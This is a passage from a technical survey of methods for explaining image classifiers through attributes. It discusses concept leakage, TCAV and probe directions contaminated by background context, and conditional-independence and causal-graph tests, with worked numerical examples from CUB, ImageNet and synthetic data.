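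Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be useful when the attribute list is incomplete, and they count CUB as such a case. But they argue that nobody can call the leakage benign without knowing where the extra information comes from and whether the scores still depend on the attributes they name. Espinosa Zarlenga describes the full list of 112 attributes as complete, because every species has its own combination of class-level labels. Both descriptions are right for the labels they refer to. However, the class-level list is complete only because of the majority vote, and where a part is hidden or atypical, a model can predict the resulting label only from context.

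"Localisation" can also mislead here, since it refers to a place in the model's representation, not in the image. A model could meet both conditions while computing its "red wing" score from the head. The experiments on benign leakage measure attribute accuracy, class accuracy, the effect of corrections and the weights of the class predictor, none of which would reveal this.

Later work also casts doubt on whether the two conditions make corrections safe. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), co-written with Espinosa Zarlenga, proves that correcting an attribute can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost does. This happens because the correction changes the score but not the remainder, which can give the class predictor a combination it did not learn to handle. Espinosa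 Zarlenga had already noted that the class predictor matters as well as the two conditions.

They then trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 CUB attributes, using Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, and corrected the attributes one by one in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average class error, but in 91.2 percent of the orders, the error was at some point higher than with no corrections. These increases were small: the largest increase in class loss averaged 0.0054. Adding a training term that penalises any correction that raises the loss reduced the share of such orders to 51.4 percent and the average largest increase to 0.0004.

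## Attribute directions found inside an already trained classifier

A BagNet shows where its own attribute scores come from, but it cannot explain an ordinary classifier that is already in use. Researchers examine such a network with probes, usually assuming that it represents an attribute such as "red wing" as a direction in activation space, so that images of red-winged birds lie further along this direction than other images. But images of marshes may also lie further along it.

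### From a probe to a TCAV score

The standard method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). It finds a direction for "red wing" as follows:

1. Collect images that show a red wing, and a second set of random images. For some attributes, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 examples.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the activations of one layer as a long vector z.
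3. Train a linear probe on these vectors. It predicts "red wing" when v · z + b > 0, and training sets the weights v and the offset b.
4. Scale v to length 1.

The result is the concept activation vector (CAV). It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the red-winged side.

The TCAV score relates this direction to a class k, such as "red-winged blackbird". Let h_k be the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the score for that class. The sensitivity of an image x with activations z is

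S(x) = ∇h_k(z) · v

This is how fast the class score rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score counts how often it rises:

TCAV = (number of images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of class k)

A score near 1 means that moving along the direction raises the class score for almost every image, and a score near 0 means that doing so lowers the class score for almost every image. A score near 0.5 implies no consistent effect, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025).

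A concept activation vector (CAV) can be computed even from a meaningless set of images. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep an attribute only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test helps filter out attributes whose scores reflect noise, but it doesn't detect the influence of context. If most of the photographs used to represent "red wing" also show a marsh, the CAV will point partly towards marshes in every repetition.

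Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied how often the caption was right, and trained a network on each version. If a network still did well on photographs without captions, it had used the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched these results. But for the caption examples, Kim and colleagues had shuffled all the other pixels, so those examples contained almost no context. Nobody can collect similarly isolated examples of an attribute like red wings, because photographs of red wings also show birds.

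### One score for three different classifiers

A mixed direction v makes the TCAV score ambiguous. This is easiest to see when only one linear layer follows the probed activations z. The class score is then w · z plus a constant, so its gradient is the weight vector w for every image. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the TCAV score is then 1 if w · v is positive and 0 otherwise. This applies to the last layer before the output in many common networks, including ResNets.

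Suppose a layer has two activations, one for the redness of the wing and one for the marsh, and the probe's direction is v = (0.8, 0.6).

| Classifier | Weights w (wing, marsh) | w · v | TCAV score for "red wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the wing | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Uses only the marsh | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Uses the marsh, counts a red wing against the class | (−0.5, 1) | 0.2 | 1 |

All three classifiers get the highest possible score. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the sensitivity as well as its sign, but this would not remove the ambiguity, because a value of 0.6 could come from the weights (0, 1) or from (0.75, 0).

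In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of ambiguity in a trained network. They generated pictures of simple shapes in which only triangles could be red, and one of the classes was "striped triangles", whatever their colour. "Red" got a high TCAV score for this class, but not when every shape was equally likely to be red. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used redness. But it could still have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake, because every red shape in these pictures is a triangle. The TCAV score fits both explanations, but recolouring the triangles would settle whether the network used redness.

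The same mixing may explain why TCAV gave colour an importance of 1.0 in Goyal and colleagues' bar drawings, although recolouring a bar had no effect on the network.

### Why a probe picks up context

A probe is likely to use the marsh if doing so improves its accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may use context even when the attribute's own activations are enough for perfect accuracy.

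| Bird | Wing activation | Marsh activation |
|---|---|---|
| Dull red wing, marsh | 1 | 1 |
| Vivid red wing, beach | 3 | −1 |
| Dull brown wing, beach | −1 | −1 |
| Clearly brown wing, marsh | −3 | 1 |

The wing activation alone separates red from brown perfectly, and the two dull birds are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. But the direction (0.71, 0.71), which weights wing and marsh equally, puts all four birds at a distance of 1.41. Many probes maximise the distance from the boundary to the closest examples, so they end up with the mixed direction. Marshes are no more common behind red wings than behind brown ones in this set. The probe uses the marsh only because it happens to agree with the label for the two dull birds.

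Kumar and colleagues ran their experiments on text models, but their proof applies to any linear probe trained to maximise this distance. Support vector machines maximise it explicitly. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the same solution if a linear boundary can separate the training examples perfectly. Such a boundary usually exists when a layer has far more activations than there are examples.

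The choice of examples can reduce the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the probe's training images from one class, so that features of the class cannot help separate them. For "red wing", this would mean comparing blackbirds that show the wing with blackbirds that do not. This comparison requires image-level labels, and differences in pose would remain.

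### A horse probe that never saw a horse

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, examined how far ordinary probes depend on such correlations. They probed a late layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Their attributes were the presence of 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, in photographs that came with outlines of the objects. For each object, they built a deliberately wrong probe:

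1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Apply it to more images without a horse, and collect 50 that it wrongly marks as showing one.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from the horse-free images of step 1, as if the false positives showed horses.
4. Test both probes on the same 200 new images, half of which really show a horse.

The second probe's training images contain no horses. Yet false-positive probes like this one were right for 74 percent of test images on average, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. The directions were also similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects found in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44. The false positives for "car" often showed roads and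 buildings.

The experiment proves that a probe's accuracy does not guarantee that its direction represents the target, but it does not measure how much of an ordinary probe's evidence is contextual. The false positives are all images that the ordinary probe classified as "horse", so a second probe trained on them will tend to point the same way whatever the first one learned. Some false positives may also resemble the target itself. Those for "dog" seem to share features of living animals, and a probe that responds to fur and legs is using pixels on the dog, even if those features don't distinguish a dog from a cat.

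### Hard accuracy, segmentation score and augmentation robustness

Since ordinary accuracy is unreliable, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three other measures. One of them, hard accuracy, is the probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have each been replaced with a random image that does not contain the object. A probe that recognises horses by their pasture should fail on these images.

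The segmentation score measures how much of the evidence for the object lies inside its outline. A linear probe's output is a sum, so each cell (i, j) of the activation grid has an exact contribution:

φ(i, j) = b / (number of cells) + Σ_c v_c(i, j) × z_c(i, j)

Here c indexes the layer's feature maps. The score is the sum of positive contributions inside the outline divided by their sum over the whole grid, averaged over images.

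Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's output changes when the image changes but the object remains. If Δz is the change in the activations, then

robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

The measure is 1 if the activations change only at right angles to v, and 0 if they change only along v. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed it for mirroring images, adding noise, removing colour and changing the background.

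The table gives their main results for probes trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without. A mean-difference probe takes the average activations of images with the object minus the average of those without, and doesn't require training a classifier. Mask-trained and pooled probes are remedies, explained in the next part.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
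|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Mask-trained | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Average of ordinary and mask-trained | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Mean difference, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Mask-trained, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
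| Average of both, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

Chance is 0.5, so replacing the backgrounds cuts the ordinary probe's margin above chance by about 85 percent, from 0.329 to 0.051. The mask-trained probe's margin falls by only about a third, from 0.133 to 0.090, but it was small to begin with.

The loss may have occurred because the probes relied on the background, or because the pasted images are so unnatural that the network's activations no longer represent the object well. No probe exceeded 0.607, which fits either explanation. Pasting each horse onto a different pasture would be a useful control because it creates the same artificial edges but keeps the usual context. Still, the mask-trained probes used the same activations and did better on these images, despite much lower accuracy on ordinary images, so unnatural images cannot fully explain the ordinary probes' failure.

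The segmentation score also needs a baseline. A map that spread its evidence evenly over the image would get a score equal to the fraction of the image that the object covers, so 0.161 would be no better than an even spread if objects covered 16 percent of the image on average. As with saliency maps, a cell's position is only a rough guide to where its evidence comes from.

On its own, robustness is the least informative of the three measures, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With 10,000 dimensions, a random direction would have an average robustness of about 0.992, slightly more than the best unpooled probe in the table, even though it detects nothing. High robustness is therefore useful evidence only if the probe is also accurate.

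### Training probes on masks and pooling over positions

A mask-trained probe learns from the object's outline as well as the label. Training penalises positive contributions φ (excluding the offset b) in cells outside the outline and negative ones in cells inside it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the resulting directions respond less to grass around horses and water around boats. They also respond to different parts of the object. For "car", the ordinary probe favoured wheels and pieces of road, while the mask-trained one favoured shiny metal, which covers more of the car. Wheels may identify a car better than metal does, which could help explain the mask-trained probe's lower accuracy. Averaging the two directions lost little or no accuracy and improved hard accuracy by about 0.02.

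Pooling restricts the probe to one weight per feature map at every position, whereas an ordinary probe can give a feature a high weight in one corner of the image and none elsewhere. Nicolson and colleagues showed that if the stripes in the training images are always on the left, the CAV also depends on the left side. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that many of their "building" probes responded to the upper corners, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Pooling made this much less common and raised accuracy and hard accuracy for every type of probe in the table.

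More training images also helped the ordinary and mask-trained probes, but not the mean-difference ones. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show a pasture, the one without a pasture barely changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it.

These experiments concern whole objects, and attributes of parts, such as "red wing", are harder. Hard accuracy, like other tests that replace the background, cannot detect a probe that infers "red wing" from the head. Mask training could make a probe rely more on the wing than on the head, but it requires wing outlines, which CUB lacks.

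### Subtracting the context direction

If a probe's direction mixes attribute and context, another possible remedy is to find a direction for the context and subtract it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the false-positive direction u for this purpose:

v_new = v − (u · v) u

The dot product u · v measures how far v points along u, and the formula removes that part, so v_new is perpendicular to u. They applied the formula to the "car" probe and generated synthetic images that match the original and corrected directions as closely as possible. The images for the original direction contained vegetation and road, which were much less prominent after the subtraction. Their evidence for this correction is visual, and the main results include no accuracy or segmentation score for the corrected directions.

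The two-activation example shows when the subtraction works. Suppose the network represents a red wing as (1, 0) and a marsh as (0, 1), and the probe's direction is again v = (0.8, 0.6). The probe responds to a red wing with 0.8 and to a marsh with 0.6. With a pure context direction u = (0, 1), the dot product of v and u is 0.6 and the formula gives (0.8, 0). This new direction still responds to a red wing with 0.8 but no longer responds to a marsh.

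But u usually comes from a probe too, so it may also contain some of the wing signal. If u = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.96 and the result is (0.8 − 0.576, 0.6 − 0.768) = (0.224, −0.168). The subtraction removes 72 percent of the wing signal and makes a marsh count as evidence against a red wing.

Attribute signal can also disappear when both directions are correct, if the network represents the attribute and its context in overlapping directions. Suppose the network represents a red wing as (0.8, 0.6) and a marsh as (0, 1), and the probe finds the wing's direction exactly.

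| Case | Response to wing, before → after | Response to marsh, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pure context direction, no overlap in the network | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0 |
| Context direction contains some of the wing | 0.80 → 0.22 | 0.60 → −0.17 |
| Wing and marsh overlap in the network | 1.00 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0 |

In the last case, removing the response to the marsh also removes 36 percent of the response to the wing. Rescaling the new direction to length 1 raises the wing response to 0.80 but also amplifies noise.

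Kumar and colleagues found similar damage when they removed directions from text classifiers. Even when a classifier had not used the unwanted attribute, removing that attribute's direction made the classifier either use it or lose accuracy on its main task. Repeated removal could destroy all the information the classifier needed. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction may be no better than adding the false positives to the probe's training set as examples without the object.

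### Training directions to be perpendicular

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust all the directions together instead of subtracting one from another. They start from mean-difference directions and continue training with a penalty:

total loss = loss for fitting the attributes + α × ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one attribute's direction, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of directions. The penalty is zero when the directions are all perpendicular to each other, and α sets its weight.

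The tests used VGG16 and ResNet18 networks, with the 40 attributes of the CelebA faces and with FunnyBirds images in which each type of beak came with a particular tail 70 percent of the time. Within 300 rounds of training, the directions became almost perfectly perpendicular. Their AUC fell only slightly on average, though it rose for "pale skin" and fell for "young". With a very large α, the AUC dropped sharply.

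A stable AUC is weak evidence that a direction isolates its attribute. In CelebA, neckties appear almost only on men, so a "necktie" direction that responds to male faces also has a high AUC. In a more informative experiment, Erogullari and colleagues added the original and adjusted "necktie" directions to the internal representation of an image generator. The original direction added a moustache and eyeglasses along with the tie, while the adjusted one mostly added just the tie.

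In the other experiment, they planted a correlation by printing a timestamp on 40 percent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 percent of the rest, then trained a network to recognise blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The network learned to use the timestamp, and its accuracy fell when every test image had one. Suppressing the original timestamp direction raised that accuracy only slightly and greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. When they suppressed the adjusted direction instead, the network did well on both sets of images. Heatmaps for the original direction highlighted the box as well as the timestamp, while those for the adjusted direction concentrated on the timestamp.

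This is better evidence than the subtracted "car" direction, because Erogullari and colleagues knew which correlation they had planted and measured the effect on the classifier. But perpendicular directions can still mix attributes. In the two-activation example, (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are perpendicular, yet each combines wing and marsh. The penalty also acts only on attributes in the list, so a "red wing" direction can still include the marsh if nobody has labelled marshes. And some attributes should not have perpendicular directions. Kim and colleagues expect related attributes, such as brown and black hair, to have directions far from perpendicular, and Nicolson and colleagues often found that the directions for mutually exclusive colours point partly away from each other.

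### A clean direction may still go unused

Finding a "red wing" direction, even a pure one, does not show that the classifier uses it. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *ICON decomposition* with a network that diagnoses skin lesions. They excluded every photograph with a visible microscope lens from the training data, so the network could not have learned to treat a lens as a sign of melanoma. Then they inserted lenses into the test images, more often for melanomas than for other lesions, and tested how important the lens was to the network.

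A linear probe assigned the lens more importance as its correlation with melanoma in the test images rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The lens accounted for at most 12 percent of the total importance across all attributes and classes. The network was the same throughout, so the increase came entirely from the images used to examine it. Two versions of TCAV also assigned the lens substantial importance, although TCAV should avoid this error because it measures the effect of a direction on the class score. Moving along a lens direction that is partly a melanoma direction will raise the melanoma score, just as moving along the mixed "red wing" direction raised the class score of a classifier that used only the marsh.

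TCAV scores can also look sensible when the directions are poor. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With every type of probe, moving along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70 percent of the time, even though the probes differed widely in hard accuracy. They take this as a sign that all the directions capture something of the dog. It also means that we cannot tell from a plausible pattern of TCAV scores which directions include the dog's surroundings. Rane and colleagues trace such errors to examining one attribute at a time, and instead measure each attribute's importance given all the others.

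## Statistical tests that hold the other attributes fixed

An image classifier's output can vary with an attribute merely because the attribute usually appears with something else. Researchers can check for this by comparing only images that agree on the other attributes. To test the link from attributes to class, they take "striped" and "grass" as given for each image and check whether the output "zebra" depends on the stripes.

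Suppose a set of 100 images contains 45 striped animals on grass, 5 striped animals without grass, 5 plain animals on grass and 45 plain animals without grass. A classifier outputs "zebra" whenever it detects grass. The table shows how many images get that label.

| | Grass | No grass | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 45 of 45 | 0 of 5 | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Plain | 5 of 5 | 0 of 45 | 5 of 50 (10%) |

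Across all images, stripes seem to raise the share classified as "zebra" by 80 percentage points, but they make no difference among images with grass or among images without it. An attribute is marginally important if the output varies with it across all images, and conditionally important if the output still varies with it when the other attributes are held fixed. Here, stripes are marginally but not conditionally important, while grass is both. This comparison requires no image editing, but it depends entirely on the ten images that contain stripes or grass but not both.

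### Three definitions of importance

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, turn these ideas into hypothesis tests for a fixed classifier. An encoder turns an image into a vector H, and a function g turns H into a score Ŷ for one class. The score Z_j for attribute j is the dot product of H with a direction for that attribute. The direction can be a CAV or, in a model such as CLIP, the vector for the attribute's name. Z_−j stands for the scores of all the other attributes, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Each definition has a null hypothesis, which the data must contradict before the attribute counts as important:

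- Global importance: Ŷ ⊥ Z_j. The class score does not vary with the attribute score across images.
- Global conditional importance: Ŷ ⊥ Z_j given Z_−j. The class score does not vary with the attribute score among images with the same other scores.
- Local conditional importance: g(H_S) and g(H_S∪{j}) have the same distribution. This concerns a single image and a chosen set S of other attributes. H_S is a random vector that matches the image's scores on S, and H_S∪{j} also matches its score on attribute j.

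For the grass classifier, the global null hypothesis about stripes is false and the global conditional null hypothesis is true. For an image of a striped animal on grass, the local result depends on S. If S is empty, the classifier labels half of all random draws "zebra", compared with 90 percent of draws restricted to striped animals, so stripes are important. If S contains grass, both shares are 100 percent, so stripes are unimportant.

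These tests can disagree with TCAV, which depends on the angle between an attribute's direction and the gradient of the class score. If a network represents stripes as (1, 0) and grass as (0, 1), a classifier with weights (0, 1) is perpendicular to the stripes direction, but its output still varies with stripes across images if stripes and grass tend to appear together. Teneggi and Sulam prove that, in three or more dimensions, neither perpendicularity nor independence implies the other.

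### Testing by betting

A classical test collects all the data and then computes a p-value. Teneggi and Sulam instead use a sequential test, in which an imaginary gambler bets against the null hypothesis:

1. The gambler starts with wealth K_0 = 1.
2. Before each round, the gambler uses the results of earlier rounds to choose the fraction v_t of the current wealth to stake.
3. New data determine a payoff κ_t between −1 and 1, and the wealth becomes K_t = K_(t−1) × (1 + v_t × κ_t).
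4. The test rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. For α = 0.05, this threshold is 20.

The payoff compares real data with altered data that would be equally likely if the null hypothesis were true. In each round, the test for global importance takes two images and swaps their scores for the attribute. The test for global conditional importance takes one image and replaces its score Z_j with a random draw from the distribution of Z_j among images with the same other scores. A function estimated from earlier rounds measures how strongly the real and the altered data each show the suspected dependence. The payoff is the hyperbolic tangent of the difference between these two measurements, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

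A simpler payoff is enough for the grass classifier. A match is a striped animal labeled "zebra" or a plain animal not labeled "zebra". The payoff is 1 if the real data contain more matches than the altered data, −1 if they contain fewer, and 0 if the numbers are equal. The gambler always stakes half of the current wealth, so a win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss halves it.

In the global test, the gambler wins if one image is striped and has the label "zebra" and the other is plain and does not have that label. The probability of a win is 2 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.405, and the probability of a loss is 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005. Eight wins raise the wealth to 1.5⁸ = 25.6, so the test typically rejects after about 20 rounds, or 40 images.

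The conditional test draws the replacement from images with the same value for the grass attribute. On grass, 90 percent of animals are striped, so the probability that the real animal is striped and its replacement plain is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The reverse is equally likely. The two outcomes are also equally likely without grass, so the gambler has no advantage and the expected wealth stays at 1.

The threshold controls false positives because bets against a true null hypothesis are fair. If many gamblers each started with 1, made such bets and stopped on reaching 20, their average wealth could not rise above 1. If more than 5 percent of them reached 20, those gamblers alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, so at most 5 percent can reach it. This limit, Ville's inequality, holds however long the test runs.

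Teneggi and Sulam rank attributes by how quickly their tests reject. When testing several attributes, they raise the thresholds to limit the expected share of rejections that are false. With 20 attributes, the wealth must reach 400 for the first rejection, 200 for the second and 133 for the third.

### How the rankings differ in practice

Teneggi and Sulam tested eight vision-language models on AwA2, where the attribute labels apply to whole species. For each of ten species, they tested its ten most frequent attributes and ten randomly chosen attributes that it lacks. The table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked attributes that the species has. A random ranking would average 0.50.

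| Model | Global ranking | Global conditional ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet50 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| FLAVA | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| ALIGN | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| BLIP | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Holding the other attributes fixed made the biggest difference for the three CLIP models. The conditional tests also rejected the null hypothesis less often, even though Teneggi and Sulam allowed them 800 samples instead of 400, and they took longer.

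The conditional rankings are only slightly better than chance by this measure, but that does not make them worse explanations. A conditional test should give a low rank to an attribute that adds no information beyond the others, even if the animal has it. An attribute that the animal lacks can matter, because its absence may count for or against a class. The AwA2 labels describe the animals, not what the models use, so we cannot use them to determine which ranking is more faithful.

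The local test seemed to do much better on CUB. Teneggi and Sulam tested seven present and seven absent attributes in each of 100 photographs, using the crowdworkers' annotations instead of model scores. The F1 score, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of attributes that were found, was 0.93 with one other attribute held fixed and 0.88 with four.

The choice of attributes probably explains much of this success. The seven attributes marked as present were the most typical of the species compared with other birds. Restricting the random draw to birds with one of these attributes includes more birds of that species and so raises the species score, whatever part of the bird the classifier uses. Most birds lack most attributes, so restricting the draw to birds without a given attribute usually changes little. A classifier that used only the head could therefore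 do well on this test.

### When the real evidence is not on the list

Teneggi and Sulam also trained a network to count coloured digits in synthetic pictures, then tested how its count of red threes depended on its counts of the other digits. They had generated the pictures so that the number of red threes depended on the numbers of green fives and orange threes. The local test found green fives important only in pictures that contained orange threes, which is consistent with that design. Grad-CAM highlighted only the red threes, which Teneggi and Sulam present as a weakness of saliency maps.

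The saliency map may better describe what the network used. The network's counts were more than 99 percent accurate, whereas guessing the number of red threes from the other digits would be right at most 90 percent of the time. The network must have counted the red threes themselves, so adding a green five to a picture would probably not change that count. Green fives seemed important because the test did not hold the visible red threes fixed. Likewise, a researcher who lists stripes but not grass cannot hold grass fixed, and can only compare 90 percent with 10 percent.

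A method that learns a causal graph can sometimes detect a hidden common cause. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) applies an existing algorithm, FCI, to the classifier's output and human labels for the images. FCI starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two are independent given some set of the others. It then uses the pattern of independences to work out directions for the remaining links. The researchers specify only that the output cannot cause the image's content. A link between an attribute and the output can then mean that the attribute is a cause of the output, that a hidden common cause connects the two, or that the data leave both possibilities open.

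Sani and colleagues tested FCI on 5,000 generated images of bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a positive label more likely. Horizontal bars and circles made rectangles more likely, but rectangles had no effect on the label. A ResNet18 learned to predict the label with 81 percent accuracy. The researchers then left circles out of the attributes given to FCI. It correctly reported vertical bars as a possible cause of the classifier's output, and linked rectangles to the output only through a hidden common cause.

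The horizontal bars made this possible. With vertical bars held fixed, horizontal bars don't help predict the output. They would if rectangles affected the output, because horizontal bars make rectangles more likely. Once rectangles are held fixed too, horizontal bars do help predict the output, since a rectangle without a horizontal bar suggests a circle. Only a hidden cause shared by rectangles and the output fits this pattern. Given enough data, a test that held all the other listed attributes fixed would wrongly flag both rectangles and horizontal bars, so holding more attributes fixed is not always safer.

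FCI relies on strong assumptions. No attribute may be fully determined by another, and every independence in the data must reflect a missing causal link rather than two effects that cancel out. FCI also needs a suitable extra variable, such as the horizontal bars, because with only stripes and the output "zebra" it could not rule out a hidden cause.

On CUB, Sani and colleagues explained a classifier of nine broad groups of birds. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were the attributes most consistently identified as causes or possible causes of its output across 50 resampled datasets. However, this measure includes links that a hidden common cause could explain. Species is an obvious candidate because it influences nearly every attribute, so the result does not establish that the classifier used the wings. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no known answer to check the graph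 against, and suggest testing it by editing images.

Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022) also build causal graphs in *CHIME*, but do not search for hidden common causes. They show crowdworkers the salient patches of an image and ask them to name the objects, colours and shapes. They then either assume that objects influence colours and shapes and that all three influence the class, or use an algorithm to infer the direction between each pair of variables. They estimate the size of each effect with linear regression.

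Biswas and colleagues planted colour biases in photographs of kitchen utensils. They paired the dinner cutlery class with bronze cutlery and black backgrounds, and light bronze and black had the largest effects for that class. For fish slices, the top five concepts did not include the planted green background but did include blue, which had been added to a few images as noise. The method also cannot tell a yellow spoon from a yellow background if both appear only as "yellow".

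### Using the class label to remove context

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, try to remove context that nobody has named. They borrow the idea of an instrumental variable from statistics. An instrument is correlated with the quantity of interest but independent of the hidden confounder, so the part of the quantity that the instrument predicts is free of confounding. Here the instrument is the class label. They assume that

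attribute label = f(class) + h(confounder) + noise

If the confounder and the noise are independent of the class, averaging the attribute labels within each class turns the confounder and noise terms into a constant. Bahadori and Heckerman therefore replace each image's attribute labels with the class averages, train a network to predict these averages from the image, and predict the class from the predicted averages.

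In one CUB photograph, reflections made a pelagic cormorant look green, and the annotator marked its back as definitely green, a value of 1. The new model corrected this mistake by predicting 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12. But class averages, like class-level labels, remove differences between images of one species, whether those differences come from misleading light or from the attribute itself.

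The main assumption is also doubtful because scenes often depend on the class. In the grass example, if all the striped animals are zebras, then 90 percent of zebras stand on grass, compared with 10 percent of other animals. The class label is then not independent of the grass, and averaging cannot remove its influence.

Bahadori and Heckerman report that the new model's top five predictions included the right species for 49.3 percent of images, up from 39.5 percent. An improvement is unsurprising when the attribute targets encode the species. They also found that, for 112 of the 312 attributes, a network's predictions from the photograph were more accurate than the species average, and they suggest noise or confounding as the reason. Direct evidence would have the same effect, since someone who looks at an individual bird can describe it better than someone who knows only its species.

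| Method | Main assumption | Result if nobody lists grass |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional tests (Teneggi and Sulam) | The estimated distribution of each attribute score given the others is correct | Stripes look important |
| FCI graphs (Sani and colleagues) | Independences reflect missing causal links | A hidden cause remains possible, and a suitable extra attribute may reveal it |
| Template graphs (Biswas and colleagues) | The assumed graph is right and effects are linear | Stripes look important |
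| Class averages (Bahadori and Heckerman) | The confounder is independent of the class | Grass is removed only if it is equally common in every class |

### Attributes that almost never occur apart

Even a complete list is of little use if two attributes nearly always occur together. Suppose a different classifier uses only stripes. In the simplified conditional test, the gambler wins whenever the replacement differs from the real animal and never loses. If stripes and grass agree in 90 percent of images, the probability of a win is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and eight wins take about 44 images. At 99 percent agreement they take about 400 images, and at 99.9 percent about 4,000. The classifier depends on stripes equally in all three cases, so the speed of rejection is a poor measure of how much an attribute matters. If stripes and grass always agree, neither is important given the other, even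 though the classifier uses one of them.

Sani and colleagues faced the same shortage of informative images. They merged the 312 CUB attributes into 26 and held at most four fixed at a time. Even so, four attributes with five values each would divide their 3,538 images into 625 groups, averaging fewer than six images each.

One remedy is to test correlated variables as a group. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) arranges the units of a network layer in a tree, with strongly correlated units on neighbouring branches. It tests the whole layer first, then tests smaller groups only if the null hypothesis for the larger group is rejected. For a group of |C| units out of M, it rejects the null hypothesis only if the p-value is at most α × |C|/M, which limits the probability of even one false rejection to α. The paper applies this method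 to a network that takes DNA sequences as input. For image attributes, a similar test could establish that a classifier uses stripes or grass without identifying which.

Rane and colleagues instead divide the variance of a layer's activations. Their ICON method combines the attributes and the true class into uncorrelated components, measures how much variance each component explains, and assigns shared variance to the strongest contributor. In simulated images where they knew each attribute's true importance, ICON's error two layers before the output was 0.34, compared with 0.52 for the best of seven alternatives (0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement). As irrelevant attributes became more correlated with real causes, a linear probe gave them 8 to 12 times as much importance as before, while ICON gave them at most 1.2 times as much.

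For the skin lesion network trained on images without a microscope lens, ICON always gave the lens less than 1 percent of the importance. In networks trained to use the lens, its share rose to as much as 43 percent. ICON also reports how much variance the listed attributes leave unexplained, and a large remainder can be a sign of context missing from the list. ICON assigns shared variance to the strongest contributor, but this is a convention. If stripes and grass almost always appear together, a small difference between them determines which one receives their shared variance.

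### Scores that do not measure their attributes

All of these tests treat the attribute values as correct, and errors in those values can undo the benefit of holding them fixed. In the earlier example, the classifier uses only grass. The table shows the share of images labelled "zebra" when the "grass" score is held fixed but is wrong for a random 10 percent of images.

| | Score indicates grass | Score indicates no grass |
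|---|---|---|
| Striped | 98.8% | 50% |
| Plain | 50% | 1.2% |

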